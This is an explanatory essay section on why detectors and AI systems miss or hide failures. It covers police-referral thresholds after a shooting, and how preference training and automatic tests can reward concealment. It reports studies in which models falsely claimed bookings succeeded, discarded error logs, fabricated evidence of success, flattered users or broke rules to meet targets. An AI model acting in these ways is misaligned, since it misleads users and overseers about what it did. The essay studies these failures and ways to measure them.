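The victims' families give a different account in their lawsuits. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended calling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). According to Claims Journal (2026), an OpenAI executive named Kwon said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had been involved in the original decision. British Columbia has also sued the company over its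 failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The courts have yet to decide which account is right.

By either account, the classifier flagged the user about eight months before the shooting, and the failure came afterwards, when people decided what to do. A more sensitive filter would not have helped with the first account, so this was a loss of end-to-end recall, as at Fort Totten.

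The case is weaker evidence that complaints raised the threshold, because OpenAI says it was balancing safety against users' privacy, and no established outlet has reported that complaints about earlier referrals made it more cautious. The feedback is still lopsided, since a harmless person who gets a visit from the police may well complain or sue, but if OpenAI decides not to refer a dangerous person, it will usually hear nothing more unless that person attacks someone and the police publish the attacker's name.

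David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum standard. Geist (2026), writing on Canadian technology law, agreed that companies should disclose their standards and thought the government could help develop uniform ones. But he warned against setting the threshold so low that it opened the "floodgates" to police reports.

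His concern follows from the base rate. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom reveal plans for a serious attack each year. A rule that caught 40 of them and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless users would report about 5,000 harmless people to the police each year, or 125 for every attacker it caught. Many people would accept that if each referral reliably prevented a killing, but it is harder to accept if the police can do little with most of the reports, or if a visit from armed officers endangers a distressed but harmless person.

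## Why training on human approval can reward hiding a failure

AI companies also use people's reactions to train chatbots, which can affect whether a chatbot reports its own mistakes. Suppose an AI agent tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. A customer who rates the agent's message straight away may well give a higher rating to a false claim that the booking succeeded than to an accurate report of the error, because the report is disappointing and they won't discover that the claim is false until they reach the airport. Training on such ratings can reward silent failures, in which a system reports success or carries on without telling anyone that something went wrong.

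### How preference training works

Preference training means training an AI model on human judgements of which output is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two outputs for the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each output a score. If one output scores *d* points more than another, the usual formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) that raters will choose it. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. Finally, the AI model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the AI model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

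The reward model scores responses in place of raters because people could not judge every response produced during training. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model probably won't penalize it either. Companies usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

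Users' reactions can also be used directly as rewards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests code as a programmer types. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, so it is worth showing when *p* is above 25%. This is the cost rule from the first section, with a missed suggestion counted as three times as bad as an unwanted one.

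The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. That is a good result for code completion, where a missed suggestion means a few extra keystrokes. For warnings about serious security flaws, a 25% threshold would be too strict, as would Google's limit on false alarms from code checks.

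### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF rewards when raters have incomplete information. In their model, every sequence of events has a true value, but the rater sees only some evidence of what happened, such as a log file. The rater estimates the value by averaging over the sequences that could have produced that evidence, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average estimate, which is the behaviour that looks best to raters given what they believe.

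The paper defines two ways this can go wrong. Both definitions compare the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) with the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to raters and increases the average amount by which they overestimate its value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average amount by which raters underestimate its value, but its true value is lower. The agent gives up too much in order to make a good impression.

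According to the main theorem, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best and would not select the policy that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation resembles an alarm that stays silent during a real event, while overjustification resembles one that sounds too often.

### An agent that discards error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Raters see only the log. The agent earns 1 point if it stops after installing the drivers, 11 in total if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 in total if the CUDA installation fails.

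The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failed installation then leaves no trace in the log, which looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. People dislike hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further *r* points.

Let *q* be the probability, in the rater's mind, that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The rater values such a log at (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q*(−4 − *r*), or 1 − *q*(5 + *r*). A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever

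*q* < 5/(5 + *r*).

If *r* is 1, RLHF would favour honest logging only if raters thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely. The table shows the average values when the CUDA installation has a 50% chance of success.

| Agent's policy | True value | Rater's estimate if *q* = 10% | If *q* = 50% | If *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
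| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

Raters who think a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure would still train the agent to discard errors. When Lang and colleagues trained a simulated agent on comparisons like these, its behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. If raters consider concealment very serious, mild suspicion is enough to stop them from rewarding it. With *r* at 45, the cutoff falls to 10%.

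A rater's suspicion can also do harm. If the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a rater with *q* at 90% would value the resulting log at −4.4, because it might conceal a failure. The same rater would value an attempt with honest logging at −2.5, so RLHF favours the attempt even though stopping is really worth 1. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

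The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence, that raters choose according to the probability formula above, and that training uses unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real raters are less consistent and real training is less thorough, so the theorem shows which behaviour the rewards favour, but not how often a real model will adopt it.

Another assumption is that raters don't adjust their beliefs to what the agent does. If raters reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's policy, their estimates would be correct on average and the problem would disappear. In the example, raters who knew that the agent always discarded errors would treat every silent log as a failure. But to learn this, they would have to investigate some silent logs, just as operators have to check cases that raised no alarm.

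The model also leaves out anything the agent tells the rater about its own work. An agent that writes its own report can mislead the rater through that report too.

### Why a rater may prefer silence

Raters can be in a similar position to operators under production pressure. When they rate an answer, an error report makes it look unfinished and a caveat makes it longer, but the harm from a missing warning usually comes later.

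Suppose an AI assistant fails to book a flight. If it reports the failure, 60% of customers give the message a thumbs-down. If it falsely reports success, only the 10% who discover the truth before rating the message do so. The false report then gets one sixth as many bad ratings. The honest report would score better only if more than 60% of customers discovered the truth in time. These figures are invented. The incentive to hide failures is probably weaker when the ratings come from paid raters, who don't have to rebook the flight.

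Training can turn raters' modest preference into a large change in behaviour. If, in 60% of comparisons, raters choose the output that hides a failure, the reward model will score that output about 0.41 points higher than the one that reveals it. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With ideal optimisation, training multiplies the odds of hiding by e^(0.41/*k*), where *k* is the strength of the penalty. If *k* is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, and a model that originally hid 5% of its failures would hide about 75%.

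*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, but the paper's experiments confirm the direction of the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises such work as showing that, broadly, sycophancy grows if responses that endorse a user's view earn higher rewards on average than the model's other responses.

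### What a model can inherit

A model trained on human judgements could come to miss or hide failures in three ways, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A model trained on human approval can copy biased labels. If raters mark a faulty answer as correct, the reward model learns to give that fault a high score. The AI model then repeats the raters' mistake, just as software trained on doctors' overrides would repeat wrong dismissals of drug alerts. The model can do this without detecting the fault.

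A model can also learn that people dislike warnings. It may still detect the problem but mention it less often, as if its threshold for reporting had risen. If a user asks whether anything went wrong, it may well answer accurately.

Training on human approval can teach a model to conceal failures by rewarding output that makes a failure look like a success. For example, an agent might learn to discard error messages. Asking the model directly might produce another false answer, so a user would need an independent record of what the agent did.

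### Raters and wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

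The people in this study acted as detectors of wrong answers, so their recall is the share they rejected. The table shows this recall for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Two versions of the story task used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Recall before training | Recall after training |
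|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate. The people judging them were as careful after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the story questions, and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. After training, wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

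The experiment now looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model answering the questions received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding correct.

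Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer AI model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, so they have not shown that the loss of recall would disappear. Wen and colleagues' first author told them that judges in the earlier research behind the experiment had not read the whole story either. The original result still fits Lang and colleagues' theory, since the training rewarded answers that judges lacked the evidence to check. But we can learn little from it about how often this happens when developers supply that evidence.

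### Learning from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to the flight example in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small, publicly available model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to make a booking and the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it began to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it discouraged the user from making the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

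This is concealment, because the model had received the error message and its reply contradicted it. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped falsely reporting success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a failure.

In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about harmful habits, and some rewarded the model for encouraging those habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them and give the other users suitable advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it.

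The study's main weakness is that other AI models played the users. If real customers gave false reports low ratings more often than the simulated ones did, training might favour honesty. Williams and colleagues argue that a few people who reward false reports would be enough to train a model to make them, and the 2% result supports this for the advice setting. They did not run the same test on bookings, where the hidden error affects all users.

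Commercial training on real users has produced milder forms of avoidance. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding agent that Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. The training program originally discarded any example in which the agent sent an invalid command to a tool, so the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it was not penalized for code it did not write.

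Both problems arose because the agent could lose points for a bad attempt but not for a broken command or a question. The team fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures. It found the second by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then changed the reward. Users' complaints about individual answers might not have revealed the overall fall in edits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

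On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later started withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the update's other changes, such as a change in how the model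 used its memory of earlier conversations.

The decision to release the update also resembles an operator's dismissal of an alarm. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have checked these doubts, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

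OpenAI's sycophancy case is strong evidence that user approval can mislead a company about its own model. It is weaker evidence about hidden failures, because sycophancy mostly involves withholding disagreement or a warning, and flattery is easier to notice than a false report of success. OpenAI recognised the problem within days, but a user who wrongly believes a task has succeeded may see no problem to report.

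### When preferences reward a warning

Preference training can also teach a model to report failures. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if raters see everything that happened, their choices contain enough information to identify the best policy. Consistent with this, Chandna and colleagues found that accuracy rose once the reward model could compare an answer with the story. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

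Raters who can't see everything can still reward disclosure if instructed to. In the software example with *r* at 1 and *q* at 10%, a hidden failure looks worth 0.4 points and a reported one −4. A bonus of more than 4.4 points for reporting a failure would reverse the agent's choice, but a bonus of more than 15 points would make a reported failure score higher than a success.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests replacing some human judgements with explicit rules or supervision by another AI model. That could avoid the bias caused by raters' dislike of bad news, but Williams and colleagues point out that AI judges may also have access to only part of what happened.

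Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users of Cursor's coding agent may be harder to fool than simulated ones because they need the work to succeed. In a comparison of versions, the share of the agent's edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Lasting edits are better evidence than an immediate rating because users have had time to find and remove faults, but edits with unnoticed bugs also stay in the code.

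## Whether current AI models hide failures, and whether preference training is the cause

Williams and colleagues knew why their model began to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because they had set up the ratings that trained it. The cause is harder to identify in commercial models, which go through several kinds of training that developers rarely describe in full. Evidence that a commercial model hides failures therefore doesn't show whether it learned to do so from people's ratings or from something else.

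An agent can also mislead the user without concealing anything, by reporting success when it hasn't noticed its mistake. Better checks would help in that case, but they won't help much if the agent saw an error message and reported success anyway. Most of the recent evidence is about coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run programs with little supervision, because researchers can go through a record of every command.

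### Programs that report success after a failure

Agents can write software that hides failures later, when other people run it. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, presents a scanner that searches code for this fault. One of his examples, simplified and with the names changed, looks like this:

```
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("save failed")
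    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the save fails, the program writes a line in a log and still returns "ok". A shop using it would tell the customer that the order had gone through, and nobody would learn of the failure until someone read the log or the customer complained. The safer version stops with an error when the save fails.

Parris ran the scanner on 955 files from changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects, and on 955 files by human programmers in the same languages and of similar sizes. The AI files had 415 high-severity findings (0.435 per file) and the human files had 231 (0.242 per file), so the AI rate was 80% higher. The clearest difference was in error handling, where AI files failed the scanner's check 263 times and human files 185 times. Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, so the scanner was not simply flagging all AI code.

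These findings are patterns in the code, not failures that anyone observed. Parris accepts that some are intentional. For example, a news site may sensibly show an article even if the advert beside it fails to load. He designed the checks around habits he had noticed in AI-written code, so the scanner may be better at spotting the ways AI models hide errors than the ways people do.

The results also depend heavily on which files are in the sample. Parris earlier ran a pilot with 100 files per language in each group. The table shows high-severity findings per file in both comparisons.

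| Language | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Larger comparison, AI | Larger comparison, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In Python, the human rate hardly changed between the two comparisons, but the AI rate nearly tripled. Both AI samples came from the same collection of agents' work. In the pilot, 22 of the 32 findings in human-written TypeScript came from one file. The larger comparison drew its AI files from only 135 projects, compared with 279 for the human files, so a few projects with careless error handling could have raised the AI rate.

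Parris did not match the files by age or by kind of software. A program that uses databases and networks has many more errors to handle than one that does arithmetic, and so has more chances to handle them badly. The larger comparison is still reasonable evidence that the agents' code contained more of these patterns, since the difference was in the same direction in all three languages, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

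### Agents that don't notice their mistakes

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of 73 tasks, an agent had to build a software feature and then extend it in one or more stages, always working on its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked.

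In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed in only 50 stages, and repaired the error in 34 of them. Three AI models assigned these labels from the agents' records, and a researcher who judged 60 of the stages without seeing the labels agreed with them on 56.

The agents failed to notice their failures rather than concealing them. They had no outside sign that anything was wrong, and their instructions for each new stage did not mention the earlier ones. They also didn't look much harder after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions on testing, both after stages it had failed and after stages it had passed.

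An agent's own tests can detect its failures, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of their recall. Across all ten agents there were about 2,630 stages, and the new behaviour failed the hidden tests in 1,304 of them. Agents finished 367 stages with one of their own tests failing, and in about 200 of those the new behaviour also failed the hidden tests. The agents' final tests therefore had a recall of about 15%. Their precision was about 55%, hardly better than chance, because about half of all stages failed.

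The agents' response to these warnings resembles an operator's dismissal. In 321 of the 367 stages, the agent declared that the failing test was unrelated to its work or had already been failing. In only 23 cases had it run the test on the earlier code, which would have shown whether it was right. Many of the dismissals may have been right, since about 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour.

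Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, found similar overconfidence outside programming. They gave an agent, running on either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks in the business software of an invented company, such as filling customers' orders within a budget. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong, though the paper gives no exact rate. In one task, company policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The software recorded each supplier's country, but the agent picked suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern".

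Ivanov and colleagues think the agent was unaware of such mistakes because of the feedback it received. The business software rejected a badly formed command immediately, but it accepted an order that broke company policy and showed no error. The agent's feedback was therefore also one-sided, and it took the absence of an error message as proof that its work was correct.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses "silent failure" in a narrower sense, to mean a repair that passes the available tests but leaves or creates a security flaw. The paper reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 repair attempts, or about 17%. In one case, the agent was supposed to stop attackers from injecting commands into a program. It renamed some variables and limited the length of the input, but kept the unsafe instruction. The tests passed because they used only harmless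 input.

In nearly half of the 170 cases, the agent had left out a protection that the task needed. That looks like poor security work, and the classification does not show that any agent knew about the flaw and did not report it. All seven systems in the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the 17% is not a guide to current models.

### Agents that invent evidence of success

Concealment is harder to dismiss in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,184 failed attempts at tasks such as configuring a server or organising a code repository. For each attempt, reviewers marked the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median decisive error came at step 7 of a 27-step run.

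Some of these agents hadn't noticed their failures. One, running on GPT-5, tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty response as success. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and received its first error message 21 steps after the mistake.

In 26% of the failed attempts, however, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because an agent that had finished could have pointed to genuine output. Fabrication also seems to be a response to being stuck, since in 84% of these cases it began at or after the point of no return. The agent stopped or declared failure soon after that point in only 18% of all the failed attempts.

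The reviewers identified the point of no return in hindsight, so an agent may not have known it had passed that point when it started to invent results. The seven models were also from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But false claims could not improve an agent's result, because the test checked only the final state of the computer. If the agents had learned that claiming success is rewarded, they learned it outside this test.

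Pressure in the instructions may also matter. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent could meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. The instructions demand the result in one version of each scenario and only reward it in the other, where breaking the rule is therefore the agent's own choice.

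Models that had broken a rule in these scenarios often judged their own actions unethical when they reviewed them later, so they were able to recognise the violation. This does not prove that they recognised it at the time, because a model reviewing a finished record has no target to meet and is supposed to look for faults. Still, ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation.

Ordinary tests of agents would not reveal this behaviour. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (March 2026) points out that general benchmarks count a run as successful if it reaches the goal, whatever the agent did on the way. It argues that this scoring gives agents an implicit incentive to bypass safety rules whenever that is more efficient.

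### AI models as inspectors

Companies also use AI models to detect failures in other systems' work. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that read the beginning of an agent's run and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's requirements.

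This inspector reported few failures, and its reports were usually correct. A detector can behave this way after operators complain about it, but no operator had ever complained about this one. Part of the cause was missing information. Without the list of requirements, the inspector caught 3% of the cases where an agent had ignored a requirement, compared with 22% when it had the list. Low recall alone therefore doesn't show that training on people's approval has made an AI model report fewer failures.

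Parris compared his scanner with an AI model, MiniMax-M2, on three files from a system he had been studying. The scanner reported failures on 22 checks, and the model agreed with only five of them. He sees this as the same tendency to suppress failures. But the scanner may have been wrong about some of the other 17, since nobody established which findings were real defects.

In Bai and colleagues' study, some systems had one copy of the model review another's work. The most common kinds of silent failure in those systems all got past a reviewer. But the researchers studied only flaws that were still there at the end, so we can tell from the study that reviewers miss some security flaws, but not what share they miss. All three comparisons concern software, and an AI model that sorts patients or checks X-rays could do better or worse.

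### The argument that human approval is to blame

Parris proposes what he calls the reward-shaped failure hypothesis. People who rate an AI model's code notice immediately if the code crashes. Code that hides the error and returns something plausible looks better to them, even if the result is wrong. According to the hypothesis, the model learns over many rounds of training to avoid visible failures, and an easy way to do that is to write code that catches every error and keeps running.

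Jamie Twiss made a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He suggested that coding assistants learn from whether users accept their code, and that users tend to accept code that runs. If so, the training feedback would come from customers trying to get on with their work rather than from paid raters.

There are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. Lang and colleagues proved that training on approval can favour hiding errors when raters see only part of what happened, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that users' ratings can mislead a developer about its own model. The simulated bookings are the most direct evidence, because training on ratings led that model to deny a failure it had seen. Parris's results are also consistent with the hypothesis, since AI code differed from human code most clearly in how it handled errors.

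However, neither Parris nor Twiss observed any training. Parris inferred the cause from finished code, but differences in finished code can have many causes. He says the missing experiment is to give a model the same programming tasks before and after training on human feedback.

### Automatic tests as rewards

Developers can also train coding models without human raters, by running the model's code and rewarding the model if the code passes a set of tests. This could produce the same habit of hiding errors. Suppose a test calls the `save_order` program on a machine with no database and expects the answer "ok". The model would be rewarded for code that hides the error and not for code that reports it. It would learn to hide errors even though no person had preferred code that does so.

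Ivanov and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their agent's overconfidence. They argue that coding agents get constant, clear feedback about whether code runs, and so learn to treat a job as finished once the code runs. Like Parris, they inferred this from behaviour and did not test it by training a model.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment on small open models. The researchers taught most of the models to report when they had failed a reasoning task. They then trained the models further, rewarding verified success and giving no reward for admitting a failure. Afterwards they measured disclosure as the share of failed tasks in which the model reported the failure. The paper concludes that disclosure is unstable under this kind of training, so a model's habit of admitting failure can change even if no human rater rewards silence.

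The main models in that experiment had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The researchers had also only recently taught them to report failures, and a new habit may be more fragile than one built up over long training. The experiment supports automatic rewards as a possible cause, but it can't show how much they contribute in commercial models.

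Tests can also leave error handling unchecked, and then they neither reward honesty nor punish concealment. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured which lines of agents' new code the tests ran. In Python, tests missed 81% of the lines inside error-handling blocks, but they also missed about two thirds of all the lines the study categorized. In Java, they missed 86% of the error-handling lines, of which there were only 43, and about 28% of all categorized lines. These tests came from public projects, and AI developers may use more thorough ones for training.

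A good test can cause a failure on purpose, which a hurried rater seldom does. If a test disconnects the database and requires the program to report an error, the version that answers "ok" does not pass. So whether automatic rewards encourage silent failures depends on how the tests are written.

### Human code and lack of ability

AI models learn to program from code that people wrote, and people hide errors too. Parris's human files had more than half as many high-severity findings as the AI files. A model that copied human habits would produce silent failures even without later training. Copying doesn't easily explain why the AI rate was higher, though, unless the code that models learned from was worse than the human code in his sample. That is possible, since short examples and tutorials often leave out proper error handling.

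Copying clearly contributed to the silent failures in the security study. In 42 of the 170, the dangerous instruction was already in the code the agent received, and the agent kept it.

Lack of ability explains many of the failures themselves. Zhao and colleagues attributed 33% of decisive errors to missing knowledge or skill, and 9% mostly to obstacles in the environment. In the other 58%, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or never checked an assumption. That share ranged from 44% to 80% across the combinations of model and software they tested.

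More capable agents are not yet much better at noticing their own errors. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 49.3% of features and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 17.8%, but they overlooked earlier failures at almost the same rate, 95.2% and 96.6%. The comparison is not quite fair to the stronger agent, because its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

Lack of ability also can't explain a false report, because an agent that fails at a task too hard for it could still report that it failed. Zhao and colleagues found that successful agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of runs, compared with 37% for failed agents, although both groups received such signals about equally often.

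### Differences in guessing

Leading models differ widely in how often they hide what they don't know. If preference training always made models do this, they should all do it to a similar degree. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In its tests from October and November 2026, this share ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

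The tendency to guess therefore isn't fixed in advanced models. The figures don't show which part of the training made the difference. A lower rate isn't always better, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Scoring rules can encourage guessing without any human rater. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. By the cost rule from the first section, a model whose chance of being right is *p* should answer when

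*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. A developer who trains a model without a penalty rewards it for guessing, just as a manager who counts only false alarms rewards a detector for staying silent.

Guessing is related to hiding failures but different. A model that invents the date of a treaty doesn't disclose that it lacks the information, while an agent that reports a failed booking as successful contradicts a result it has seen. A model could avoid guessing about facts and still misreport its own work.

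### How likely each cause is

Preference training can teach a model to conceal failures, but researchers have shown this only under controlled conditions. For current coding agents, automatic tests seem at least as likely a cause. They penalise visible crashes just as raters do, and developers can run them far more often than they can ask people for ratings. Both causes would lead to nearly the same finished code, so another count of badly handled errors would not show which was responsible.

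An experiment could test whether preference training causes models to hide failures. Researchers could train copies of one model on human ratings alone, on automatic tests alone, and on both, then give every copy tasks in which a tool sometimes fails. They would need to record how many failures each copy detected and how many it reported. If the copy trained on ratings alone detected as many failures as the others but reported fewer, preference training would be the likely cause of the difference.

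There is least evidence about what happens to an AI model trained on real operators' dismissals, which is the question closest to hospital monitors and security alerts. None of these researchers trained a model that way and then measured how many rare, serious failures it missed. Jackson and colleagues came close to the training step with Cursor's code-completion model, which they trained on users' reactions from a service that handles more than 400 million requests a day. But when the model wrongly held back a suggestion, users had nothing to accept or reject, so their reactions didn't record the mistake.

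Sophos's alert-triage system comes closer on the second half because the company looked for misses, although it relied on analysts' own judgment to find them.

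## Ways to measure and limit the lost detections

An alarm log doesn't record misses. To count them, someone has to check cases that raised no alarm, follow up on what happened later, or test the detector with known events.

### Reviewing cases that raised no alarm

The most direct check is to examine a random sample of unflagged cases. In the running example, after one-sided feedback has raised the threshold to 9.1%, the roughly 998,000 unflagged cases include 514 missed events. Reviewers would have to examine about 19,400 cases to find ten misses, which at five minutes each would take around 1,600 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Ten misses would still give only a rough estimate of recall, consistent with anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

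Reviews that find no misses can be even less informative. If *n* random reviews find none, they can rule out only a miss rate above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three, and it also applies to the risk of harm when hospital studies find no harm in *n* patients.

A team that reviewed 3,000 unflagged cases and found no misses could still have nearly 1,000 missed events, about twice as many as the detector catches. With the 514 misses in the example, the team would have a 21% chance of finding none. To show that recall was at least 90%, reviewers would need to check about 55,000 cases without finding a miss.

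Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mistook one harmless case in 1,000 for a real event, 19,400 reviews would add about 19 false misses to the ten real ones, so a second person should check every apparent miss. Reviewers may also overlook real events, as baggage screeners do when targets are rare.

### Sampling near the threshold

Reviewers can save a lot of work by concentrating on cases that almost raised an alarm. The table divides the unflagged cases in the example by the detector's estimate of how likely each is to be real.

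| Estimated probability | Unflagged cases | Missed events | Cases per missed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 9.1% | 10,800 | 282 | 38 |
| 0.1% to 1.0% | 55,200 | 165 | 335 |
| Below 0.1% | 932,300 | 67 | 13,900 |

The top two rows contain the 447 events that the detector stopped catching when its threshold rose. Reviewing about 300 cases from the first row and 550 from the second would reveal about ten misses. Each miss found in the first row would represent about 36 missed events, and each in the second about 100. This estimate of the 447 lost events would have about the same margin of error as an estimate of all 514 from 19,400 random reviews.

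The other 67 misses are much harder to count. Estimating all 514 with the same margin of error would take about 6,000 reviews, nearly two thirds of them from the bottom row. Some of those cases are still worth checking, because a detector may give a very low score to a kind of event it has never encountered.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling so that online platforms can report recall more cheaply. It notes that a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people judge a random sample from every group.

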